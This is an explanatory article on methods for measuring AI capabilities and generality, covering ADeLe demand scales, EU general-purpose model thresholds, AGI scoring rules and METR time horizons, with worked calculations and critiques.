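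The researchers adapted the cognitive scales from a taxonomy that draws on human psychology, animal cognition and AI. They added atypicality and volume because an item can be easy or hard for reasons unrelated to the ability it tests. For example, a model that gets a simple addition right 95% of the time gets ten right in a row only about 60% of the time, although ten additions require no more arithmetic ability than one. A further rating, unguessability, is the percentage chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75 for a question with four options.

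Each scale has a rubric that describes levels 0 to 5+ and gives three example items for each level. For example, a question about where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away might be level 4 for social cognition and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary, middle, high school, undergraduate and graduate education.

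To make the levels comparable across scales, the researchers used a rule about people. An item's level is the smallest *l* for which at least 95% of random groups of 10^*l* people would include somebody who answers correctly. (The preprint has "highest" instead of smallest, but a larger group is always at least as likely to include such a person.)

The minimum share of people who can answer an item is 26% at level 1, 3% at level 2 and about 3 in 100,000 at level 5. These figures come from the formula for the chance of at least one success in several attempts. The researchers used them as a rule of thumb for writing the rubrics, not as a measurement of how many people pass each item.

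### Rating 16,108 items

The items came from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, including law school admission questions, olympiad mathematics and medical calculations. The researchers took at most 500 items per task and left out benchmarks on which models at the level of GPT-4 scored 75% or more. They then removed items with suspect answers or ambiguous wording, and items on which two grading models did not clearly agree about GPT-4o's answer. This left 16,108 of the 21,996 items.

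Human raters needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on one scale. At that speed, all 289,944 ratings would have taken about 2,900 to 5,800 hours. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rate the items, giving it one item and one rubric at a time and telling it to reason step by step before choosing a level.

To check the results, five of the researchers rated 50 items on each scale, with three people per item. They discussed any item on which the ratings differed by two or more levels and settled the rest by majority vote. They measured agreement with an index called r_WG, which is 1 when ratings are identical and 0 when they vary as much as random ones. The index averaged 0.83 among the humans before discussion and 0.86 between their consensus and GPT-4o's ratings. Researchers usually consider 0.7 good.

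This index can overstate agreement. If most items are at level 1 or 2, two raters will seldom be far apart, even if they disagree about which items are more demanding. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this. In that study, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated items on a different set of 18 scales. On 16 of them, the two models' ratings were within one level on at least 74% of items, but the rank correlation between the ratings was as low as 0.38. On the other two scales, the correlation was 0.09 or less, and the researchers dropped them.

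### From a success curve to an ability

For each scale, Zhou and colleagues plot a system's success rate against the demand level. Hard items often have several high demands, so a failure could have several causes. The researchers therefore count an item towards a scale only if none of its other demands is higher.

For knowledge of natural sciences, this left 3,785 items. The researchers fitted a falling S-shaped curve to the results of Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, and the curve crossed 50% at a demand level of 4.3. This level is the model's ability on that scale, meaning that the model has an even chance of solving an item at 4.3 and usually a better chance below it.

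The model's average accuracy on these items was 62%. Adding hundreds of copies of every level 5 item would pull the average below 40%, but the ability, like the area under an agent characteristic curve, would not change. It stays the same only if the new items resemble the old ones in their other demands. If the added science items also required level 5 logic, the model's success rate at level 5 would probably fall. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that the estimates depend on how demands are correlated in the set of items.

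The fit also depends on two choices that matter most for very strong and very weak systems. The researchers assume that success falls to zero at level 20 and give this invented point half the total weight. They also calculate ability as the area under the curve, which equals the level where success is 50% only if the curve starts near 100%. For a shallow curve that starts at 73% and crosses 50% at level 2, the area is about 2.6.

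The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, none of them recent. Larger models scored higher mainly on the knowledge scales. Reasoning models did better on logical and quantitative reasoning, but also on identifying relevant information and on social cognition. The result for social cognition is tentative because it rests on only about 300 items.

### One item, from rubric to prediction

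One of the researchers' examples is a medical calculation about a 58-year-old man. The table shows the demand level GPT-4o assigned to this item on each scale. It also shows the chance of success on each scale for a hypothetical model with an ability of 4 on every scale, calculated using the Rasch formula with the demand level as the difficulty.

| Demand level | Scales | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
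| 0 | Learning and abstraction; social cognition; spatial reasoning; everyday knowledge; social sciences | 98% |
| 1 | Verbal expression; knowing what one knows | 95% |
| 2 | Attention; relevant information; critical thinking; quantitative reasoning; formal sciences; volume | 88% |
| 3 | Verbal comprehension; logical reasoning; atypicality | 73% |
| 4 | Natural sciences | 50% |
| 5 | Applied sciences | 27% |

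The supplement combines these chances into one prediction with a generalised mean:

*S* = [(Σ *p*ᵢ^*r* + *g*^*r*) / 19]^(1/*r*),

where the *p*ᵢ are the 18 chances, *g* is the chance of guessing correctly and *r* controls how much the lowest values count. The researchers got the best results with *r* = 0.25. If nobody could guess the answer to the medical question, *g* would be 0 and the predicted chance of success would be 66%.

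This formula gives too little weight to a single weakness. The researchers say that one insufficient ability is enough to make a model fail. But if the model's ability in applied sciences were 2 instead of 4, its chance on that scale would drop from 27% to 5%, while the overall prediction would drop only to 62%. The formula also never predicts more than 81% for an item that can't be answered by guessing, however able the model is, because *g* counts as one of the 19 values. The researchers offer the formula as a simple illustration, and their main predictions come from a method that learns from each model's results how the demands combine.

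### Predicting success on unseen items

That method is a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees. The researchers trained one for each of the 15 models, whose accuracy ranged from 10% for OpenAI's old Babbage-002 to 84% for its reasoning model o1. They compared these forests with two predictors that used the text of the question: a random forest that used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, and a small language model trained to predict success.

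They tested each predictor on items from familiar tasks, from tasks it had not seen in training, and from entire benchmarks it had not seen. The main measure is the AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to an item the model solved than to one it failed. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Predicting the model's average accuracy for every item also gives 0.5, because it does not separate one item from another. The numbers in brackets are the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates, in percentage points.

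| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 (1) | 0.81 (2) | 0.75 (4) |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 (3) | 0.74 (5) | 0.48 (11) |
| Trained language model | 0.84 (4) | 0.79 (8) | 0.69 (12) |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings separated successes from failures no better than the trained language model did, but they did so better on new benchmarks. Once the items had ratings, training the forest took about 4 seconds per model on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the language model.

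Prediction still became noticeably worse for reasoning models on new benchmarks. The AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, compared with 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. The researchers attribute this to gaps in the combinations of demands the items cover and to a shortage of very hard items. They expect a broader set of items to reverse most of the decline but have not tested this.

The supplement also reports how well smaller sets of ratings predict success:

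| Ratings used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| All but atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| A single rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

For the last row, the researchers asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. On new benchmarks, this single rating did only 0.05 worse than all 19 ratings. The results are good evidence that ratings made in advance can predict success on unfamiliar tests, but weaker evidence that a system has 18 separate abilities. Zhou and colleagues defend the longer list by pointing out that the most useful ratings differ between model families, so a short list chosen for one group of models may work poorly for another.

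### What "reasoning" benchmarks require

The ratings can also show whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure. A sensitive benchmark has items at many levels of the intended ability, and a specific one requires little of any other ability. Many of the 20 benchmarks lacked sensitivity or specificity. For example, a set of civil service examination questions is meant to test logical reasoning, but it also requires considerable levels of nearly every other ability. Three tests of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty.

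The supplement applies the same ratings to other benchmarks that people cite as evidence about reasoning:

| Benchmark | Typical demands |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | Low levels of reasoning and knowledge |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Reasoning mostly at levels 2–3 |
| GPQA (science) | Reasoning around level 3, knowledge at the top levels |
| USAMO 2025 (olympiad proofs) | Reasoning at levels 4–5 |

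GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, requires slightly less reasoning than the full set because its extra difficulty comes from other demands. Differences in how much reasoning tests require help explain why researchers reach opposite conclusions about whether language models can reason. One small DeepSeek model scores near 100% on GSM8K, 62% on the easy half of an olympiad benchmark and 13% on the hard half. If success declines along a curve as items require more reasoning, all three results are compatible with a single, moderate level of reasoning ability.

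Zhou and colleagues also dispute *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and colleagues, 2025), which found that reasoning models failed at puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi once there were enough pieces to move. In their ratings, adding pieces mainly increases volume, while the reasoning demand stays between about 2 and 4. They conclude that the failures are poor evidence of an inability to reason. This conclusion treats the length of a solution as separate from reasoning, so someone who thinks reasoning includes keeping a long plan consistent could accept all the results and still disagree.

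### Inferring several abilities at once

ADeLe estimates each ability from its own curve. *Inferring capabilities from task performance with Bayesian triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) describes an older approach that estimates the abilities together. This approach also needs only one system, as long as the items' demands vary in different ways.

Suppose one item in a robot's object-finding test requires good vision and another requires good navigation. A robot with strong vision and weak navigation has a 90% chance of passing the vision item and a 10% chance of passing the navigation item. For a robot with the opposite profile, these chances are reversed. If a robot passes the vision item and fails the navigation item, the probability of that result is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 under the first profile and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 under the second. If the two profiles were equally likely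 beforehand, the first now has a probability of about 99%. An item that required both abilities equally would not have helped to distinguish the profiles.

The actual method considers a continuous range of abilities and gives each estimate a margin of uncertainty. Its main drawback was that experts had to model each task and annotate the items by hand. Prunty and colleagues combine it with ratings from language models. They subtract each demand from the corresponding ability to get a margin *m*ₖ, and then combine the margins with the formula

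*z* = α − (1/τ) log[(1/*K*) Σ *e*^(−τ*m*ₖ)],

where *K* is the number of abilities that the item requires and α is a constant. The chance of success is 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)). When τ is near 0, the formula averages the margins, so strengths can make up for weaknesses. When τ is very large, only the weakest ability matters.

The choice of τ can strongly affect the prediction. For the medical question above, with α = 0 and an ability of 4 on every scale, the chance of success is 82% if the margins are averaged and 27% if only the weakest one counts. Prunty and colleagues chose τ by checking how well the method recovered the known abilities of simulated systems.

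### Profiles for workplace tasks

Prunty and colleagues developed this version to help employers decide which tasks to give to AI. They chose 18 capabilities that most adults share, such as working memory and theory of mind, because an employer cannot assume that an AI system has them. They rated 19,535 benchmark items and used the results to profile six AI systems.

They also surveyed 410 employees in six kinds of work, from warehousing to programming. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job, picked five capabilities for each activity and divided 100 points among them. These points became weights *w*ₖ, and the suitability of a system for an activity is the weighted geometric mean of its capabilities θₖ:

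*S* = Π θₖ^(*w*ₖ).

The six systems' performance varied more across capabilities than across model families. This suggests that, for an employer, what a task requires may matter more than the choice of model family. Prunty and colleagues cite earlier research that describes broad factual knowledge as a strength of AI systems and acting in visually complex surroundings as a weakness. The employees' answers suggested that different activities draw on a shared core of capabilities. This limits how finely the scores can distinguish between activities, because a system will get similar scores on those with similar weights.

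The score is also useful only for comparison, because the weights reflect how important each capability is but not how much of it the work requires. Suppose an activity gives three capabilities weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A system with levels of 20, 20 and 5 scores about 15, and so does a system with 15 in all three. If the activity requires at least 7 in the third capability, only the second system can do it. Prunty and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to choose what to pilot, not to replace a pilot.

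### Can correlated demands be separated?

Items that require a lot of one ability often require a lot of others. In ADeLe, two pairs of scales had correlations above 0.8, and both pairs included learning and abstraction. Zhou and colleagues argue that two abilities are distinct if an item can require much of one and little of the other, and that the correlations partly reflect which items benchmark designers happen to write. This is a reasonable defence of the concepts, but the available items may still not separate the abilities.

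Prunty and colleagues had the same problem and merged their 16 remaining capabilities into eight. Even then, every item required some language ability, and 97% required it only at level 1 or 2. Such items reveal little about how a system handles more demanding language. An evaluator would need new items that require a high level of one ability and little else, which are hard to write.

### Do human levels describe difficulty for machines?

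The rubrics rate a demand as high when few people could meet it, but a task that is hard for people may be easy for a language model. If the levels also describe difficulty for machines, models should succeed less often as the levels rise. When the researchers looked only at items on which no other scale had a higher level, success fell on 17 of the 18 scales, all but spatial reasoning. The relationship was weak for social cognition, social sciences and everyday knowledge.

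Zhou and colleagues attribute the four exceptions to the small number of relevant items. This is plausible for social cognition (343 items) and perhaps for spatial reasoning (618), but less convincing for social sciences (2,950) and everyday knowledge (4,843). Alternatively, models trained on huge amounts of text may recall obscure facts about society almost as reliably as common ones, in which case the human levels would not measure difficulty for them.

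### Can a model rate items for other models?

GPT-4o rated the items, and its results were also the easiest to predict, so its ratings might partly reflect its own difficulties. The supplement checks this in several ways. When DeepSeek-V3 rated the items instead, the AUROC was almost unchanged at 0.84, 0.81 and 0.74 on the three tests, and GPT-4o was still the most predictable model. Ratings from a much smaller Llama model gave 0.80, 0.76 and 0.71. The average correlation between GPT-4o's disagreements with the human raters and its failures on the same items was close to zero (−0.06).

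These checks make it unlikely that the predictions work only because GPT-4o rated the items, but they do not rule out an effect from how the researchers selected the items. The researchers removed items on which the graders did not clearly agree about GPT-4o's answers, which may have made GPT-4o's results less noisy than those of other models.

Language models may also share biases as raters. The supplement lists cases where GPT-4o's rating was at least two levels above the human consensus, but reports none where it was at least two levels below. For a question about the results of fertilisation, the human raters put the demand for knowledge of applied sciences at 0 and GPT-4o put it at 4.

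### Is level 4 twice as demanding as level 2?

Zhou and colleagues designed the levels as a ratio scale, on which level 4 is twice as demanding as level 2. They suggest that doubling the level should halve the log-odds of success. But the curve they fit instead lowers the log-odds by the same amount with each level. For a system with an ability of 4 and a slope of 1, the log-odds at levels 1, 2 and 4 are 3, 2 and 0.

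The rule about groups of people does not determine the ratio between levels either. The required group grows from 100 people at level 2 to 10,000 at level 4, which is 100 times as many, although the logarithm only doubles. In Prunty and colleagues' own rubrics, each level multiplies the difficulty by *e*, so level 4 is about 7.4 times as demanding as level 2. The levels probably put items in a sensible order, but the ratios between them are a convention.

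The top of the scale is a more immediate problem for testing strong models. Level 5+ includes everything from a hard graduate question to an unsolved problem, and the test has few items of either kind. The best models in the study still solved a fair share of items at level 5, so estimates of their abilities above 5 are extrapolations that depend on the shape of the curve and the assumption that they fail at level 20. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric that would divide the top category into levels 5 to 10+. But by their rule, an item at level 10 would require groups of 10 billion people, more than the world's population.

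## Turning a profile into one verdict on breadth

ADeLe gives a level for each ability, but a regulator may need a yes or no answer. The European Union's AI Act has rules for "general-purpose AI models", which it defines partly by "significant generality" and by competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. A company that puts such a model on the EU market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Somebody therefore has to decide when a profile counts as general.

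### A protocol based on four domains

Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, propose a way to decide. They wrote it as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and it does not represent the Commission's position. The protocol has four steps:

1. Specify the model and any tools it may use during the test.
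2. Exclude models that cannot take instructions for varied tasks.
3. Test the model in four domains with ADeLe, and find the demand level in each at which it succeeds half the time.
4. Combine the results into one measure of generality and compare it with a threshold.

The four domains are attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. Burden and colleagues chose them from a list of 14 abilities that also includes memory, planning and social interaction. They see these four as the minimum for a general-purpose model but accept that other choices may be defensible. To combine results across the domains, they consider several kinds of average and a rule that counts how many domains pass. They leave the choice of threshold to the authorities.

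### What each combining rule assumes

Suppose a model scores 0.9 in three domains and 0.1 in the fourth. The three usual averages are

- arithmetic mean: (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.70
- geometric mean: (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)^(1/4) = 0.52
- harmonic mean: 4 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.1) = 0.30.

If the threshold is 0.6, the model passes only under the arithmetic mean. A model with 0.7 in every domain would score 0.70 under all three. The rules differ in how much they reward an improvement in a weak domain:

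| Change to the profile | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.700 | 0.520 | 0.300 |
| One strong domain rises from 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.725 | 0.533 | 0.303 |
| The weak domain rises from 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.725 | 0.618 | 0.480 |

In the arithmetic mean, a gain of 0.1 counts the same on any score, so strengths fully make up for weaknesses. The geometric mean depends on ratios, so halving a strong score cancels out doubling a weak one. The harmonic mean works like average speed over equal distances. A driver who covers three equal stretches at 90 km/h and a fourth at 10 km/h averages only 30 km/h, because the slow stretch takes up most of the time.

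A rule that counts passes ignores how far each level is from the threshold. With a threshold of 4.0, a model with levels of 4.2, 4.1, 4.0 and 3.4 passes in three of the four domains, although its arithmetic mean is 3.93. A model with levels of 5.5, 4.5, 3.5 and 3.5 has a higher mean, 4.25, but passes in two.

The geometric and harmonic means also need a true zero. The geometric mean of four levels is the fourth root of the capability volume they enclose, so it ranks models in the same order as volume does, and moving the zero can change which of two models ranks higher.

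### Which models change category

Burden and colleagues applied the three averages to the ADeLe results of 15 models. Nine of them had a mean above 2.7:

| Model | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Passes at 3.5 | Passes at 4.0 | Passes at 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 4.40 | 4.37 | 4.34 | Yes | Yes | No |
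| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 | Yes | No | No |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3.68 | 3.66 | 3.64 | Yes | No | No |
| LLaMA-3.2-90B | 3.63 | 3.60 | 3.58 | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2.85 | 2.83 | 2.81 | No | No | No |

The choice of threshold affects the verdict much more than the choice of average. Eight of the 15 models pass at 3.5, four at 4.0 and one at 4.5, whichever average the evaluator uses. Burden and colleagues tried thresholds at intervals of 0.25, and the choice of average didn't change any model's category at any of them. At a threshold of 4.10, one model, the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, would pass under the arithmetic and geometric means but fail under the harmonic mean. Several models close to the threshold also changed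 category when Burden and colleagues varied the number of domains that must pass.

They conclude that the arithmetic mean is a reasonable choice because it is the simplest. This holds for these models and domains, but the averages agree only because each model has similar levels in all domains. If the list had included an ability the models lacked, such as storing new long-term memories, the choice of average could have mattered a great deal.

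The case for a particular threshold is also weak. GPT-4o's mean is 3.90, so it fails at a threshold of 4.0, even though Burden and colleagues describe 4.0 as roughly the point at which models that people intuitively consider general, such as GPT-4o, qualify. The much less prominent 14-billion-parameter model passes. Burden and colleagues also warn that developers could exploit small changes near the threshold. A developer might want a low score, because failing the test would avoid the obligations.

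### What the Commission uses instead

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) classify models by training compute and type of output rather than by a capability profile. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that the draft had set the figure at 10²². Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave 10²³ in July 2026.

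This criterion covers many models. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the compute threshold and another 126 that might be. By contrast, Burden and colleagues tested thresholds between 3 and 4, partly to limit how many models would qualify. According to the Act's preamble, models with at least a billion parameters that were trained at large scale should count as general. LLaMA-3.2-1B has about a billion parameters but averages only 1.61 on the ADeLe scales.

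A developer can calculate training compute without running any tests, and poor test answers cannot lower the figure. But compute is an input and does not show what a model can do. The guidelines therefore exclude models above the threshold that do only something narrow, such as transcribing speech, and may include models below it that are general enough. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Someone still has to judge generality directly in disputed cases, where a protocol like that of Burden and colleagues would be most useful.

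### A percentage score for AGI

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set a higher standard. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They base their ten domains on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which groups human mental abilities according to how people's scores on different tests vary together. Each domain is worth 10 points:

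| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Each domain has several parts with fixed weights. For example, GPT-5 gets 6 points in auditory processing, 4 for recognising speech and 2 for the quality of its voice. It gets none for rhythm, musical judgement or distinguishing the sounds within words. Hendrycks and colleagues specify the tasks but not a fixed set of questions, so different graders may reach somewhat different scores.

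In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Developers have released considerably stronger models since GPT-5, so these results are more useful for illustrating the method than for judging the abilities of current AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can be misleading. A system with full marks in nine domains and none in long-term memory storage would score 90%, yet it would have a form of amnesia. They recommend reporting the whole profile.

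The verdict on whether a system is AGI depends less on the combining rule than the intermediate scores do. A score of 100% requires full marks in every domain, so arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means would all give 100% at the same point. Changing the weights would not matter either, as long as every domain kept some weight. The rule does change intermediate scores, so it matters especially for a claim that GPT-5 is 57% of the way to AGI.

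### How 58% becomes 24%

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) recalculates the total so that strengths make up less for weaknesses. It uses the ten domain scores from the first version of the definition, which gave GPT-5 a total of 58%. Fourati combines them using the generalised mean, as Zhou and colleagues did for ADeLe's chances of success, but varies the exponent *p*. The generalised mean is the arithmetic mean at *p* = 1, approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and is the harmonic mean at *p* = −1. Averaging the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1 gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

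GPT-5's score of 0 in long-term memory storage would make its geometric and harmonic means exactly zero. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with a floor of one in a million. This tiny number has a large effect on the result:

| Measure for GPT-5 | Floor of one in a million | Floor of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 58% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 16% | 39% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 9% |
| Fourati's average | 24% | 36% |

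No test of ordinary length could distinguish an ability of 1% from one of 0.0001%, so the difference between 24% and 36% comes from an assumption, not from evidence about GPT-5. The result also depends heavily on one domain. Fourati considers a hypothetical model that matches GPT-5 except for a score of 30% in long-term memory storage. Its arithmetic mean would be 61%, only 3 points higher, but the new measure would rise from 24% to about 55%.

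Fourati argues that the lower score is more realistic because GPT-5 versions scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a later version of the ARC-AGI puzzles. This is weak support because the percentage on a benchmark depends on how hard its items are, and an easier set of puzzles would have matched the arithmetic mean instead.

The better argument is that some weaknesses limit everything else, though whether they do depends on the task. A model that remembers nothing between sessions can still answer a chemistry question, but it may fail at a project that takes weeks. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers work around poor memory with long inputs and search tools, which they call "capability contortions". They consider these inefficient and brittle, but when a workaround succeeds on a task, that is evidence that strengths can make up for weaknesses there. So no single value of *p*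 is likely to be right for every task.

### Comparing a system with a sample of people

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind framework that does not combine its ten faculties into a total. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

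An evaluator would give the same private tests of each faculty, under the same conditions, to the system and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The system's score for a faculty is the percentage of those people it outperforms. Burnell and colleagues show profiles only for hypothetical systems and are still working with other researchers to build tests for faculties that existing benchmarks cover poorly.

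They distinguish systems that fall below the human median in at least one of the ten faculties, systems that exceed it in all ten, and systems that reach the 99th percentile in all ten. The verdict therefore depends on a system's weakest faculty, however strong the others are.

Being above the median in all ten faculties is much harder than it may seem. If people's scores follow bell curves and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, only one person in 11 meets this standard. With no correlation, about one in 1,000 would. A system could therefore fail it and still have a more even profile than most people.

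Tools complicate the comparison. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because people will use it that way. But if the system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures its memory. The researchers recommend at least giving the human participants the same tools.

### Is a list of human abilities the right list?

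Humans are the only established example of general intelligence, and psychologists have spent over a century developing tests of their abilities. A list of abilities from psychology can also reveal weaknesses that AI benchmarks miss. Mathematics and coding tests would hardly reveal GPT-5's lack of long-term memory storage, because they rarely require a model to store memories.

But a theory that describes differences between people may not describe differences between AI systems. Because Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory relies on correlations between people's scores, it can miss an ability that everybody has to the same degree, even if AI systems lack it. A test may also measure something different in a machine. Repeating a list of digits tests a person's working memory, but a language model may copy the list from its input.

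The theory does not settle which abilities to include either. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that a standard version lists 16 broad abilities, and that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives sensorimotor ability half the weight in its generality score, so a system with perfect cognitive scores and no ability to sense or move would get 50%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the theory has an independent origin, but that researchers chose the weights and adapted the tests specifically for AI and should disclose those choices.

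A system scored against a list of human abilities also gets no credit for abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues mention perception by lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and the direct generation of images. They expect future versions of their framework to include such abilities, but a percentile means little when every person scores zero. A list of human abilities is therefore suitable for judging whether a system can do what people can do, but less suitable for comparing the breadth of two systems if one has useful abilities that no human has.

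### Why human norming fails at the top

Human norming means setting an item's level by the share of people who can solve it. Burden and colleagues propose a simple version for ADeLe, in which one person in 10^*l* solves an item at level *l*. On this scale, one person in ten would solve a level 1 item, and one in 100,000 would solve a level 5 item.

A few dozen answers per item are enough for the lowest levels. At level 5, an evaluator who tested 100,000 random people would expect one success, with a 37% chance of seeing none. If 1,000 people attempt an item and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, so the item could be at level 3, 5 or 10.

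Burden and colleagues suggest measuring success on easier items and extrapolating, but the result depends heavily on the shape of the curve used. Suppose 10% of people succeed at level 1 and 1% at level 2. The logistic curve that item response models use predicts that about one person in 130,000 will succeed at level 5. A curve based on the normal distribution fits the same two results exactly but predicts about one in 42 million. Testing more people at levels 1 and 2 would not show which curve is right at level 5.

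Another suggestion is to recruit experts for the hardest items. Their answers can show that an item is solvable, but the evaluator would also need to know how common such experts are and how often everyone else succeeds to assign the item a level. An item that few people can answer may also be easy for those who have the relevant knowledge. If one person in 100,000 speaks a language, a simple question in it would be at level 5, although any speaker could answer it.

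The problem affects the thresholds that Burden and colleagues tested, which used ADeLe's existing levels. If those levels matched the proposed norm, a threshold of 4.0 would require a model to solve half of the items that only one person in 10,000 can solve, and almost no human would count as general-purpose. On that scale, an item that half of all people can solve would be at level 0.3. Collecting human data could therefore change what a threshold of 4.0 means.

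## Human working time as a scale of difficulty

When evaluators cannot find out what share of people could solve a hard task, they can time the people who do solve it. METR, which tests how well AI systems work on their own, uses such times to calculate a system's "time horizon", the human working time of tasks that the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

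### Timing people on each task

The first version had 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds. Another 97, from a collection called HCAST, take between a minute and about 30 hours. The remaining seven, from a collection called RE-Bench, were machine-learning research problems that take about eight hours each.

| Human time | Example |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
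| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing trading strategies about 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics processors |

METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the human time is two hours, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half.

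METR leaves out failed attempts because people often fail for reasons that have little to do with the task. This matters because only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST tasks succeeded. If one person finishes in two hours and another gives up after six, the task counts as a two-hour task. When METR has no usable human times, an expert estimates the length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks in a later version had estimated lengths.

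### From times to a horizon

The AI system attempts each task several times, typically six to eight, and software marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*))),

where *t* is the human time of the task, *h* is the system's 50% horizon and β is the slope. This is an item response curve with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. METR knows the difficulties before any AI system takes the test and fits each system separately, so adding other systems to the comparison does not change a system's horizon. Tasks that closely resemble one another form a "family", and METR reduces their weight so that large families do not dominate. Each task in a family of 16 has a quarter of the usual weight.

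Rearranging the formula gives the human time at which the system succeeds with any probability *p*, as METR (2026) sets out in an analysis by Alexander Barry:

*t* = *h* × ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^(1/β).

Suppose a fit gives *h* = 120 minutes and β = 1. The 50% horizon is two hours. The 80% horizon is 0.2/0.8, or a quarter, of that, which is 30 minutes. If β were 2, the 50% horizon would still be two hours, but the 80% horizon would be an hour.

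| Human time of task | Chance of success, β = 1 | Chance of success, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% | 98% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 67% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 6% |

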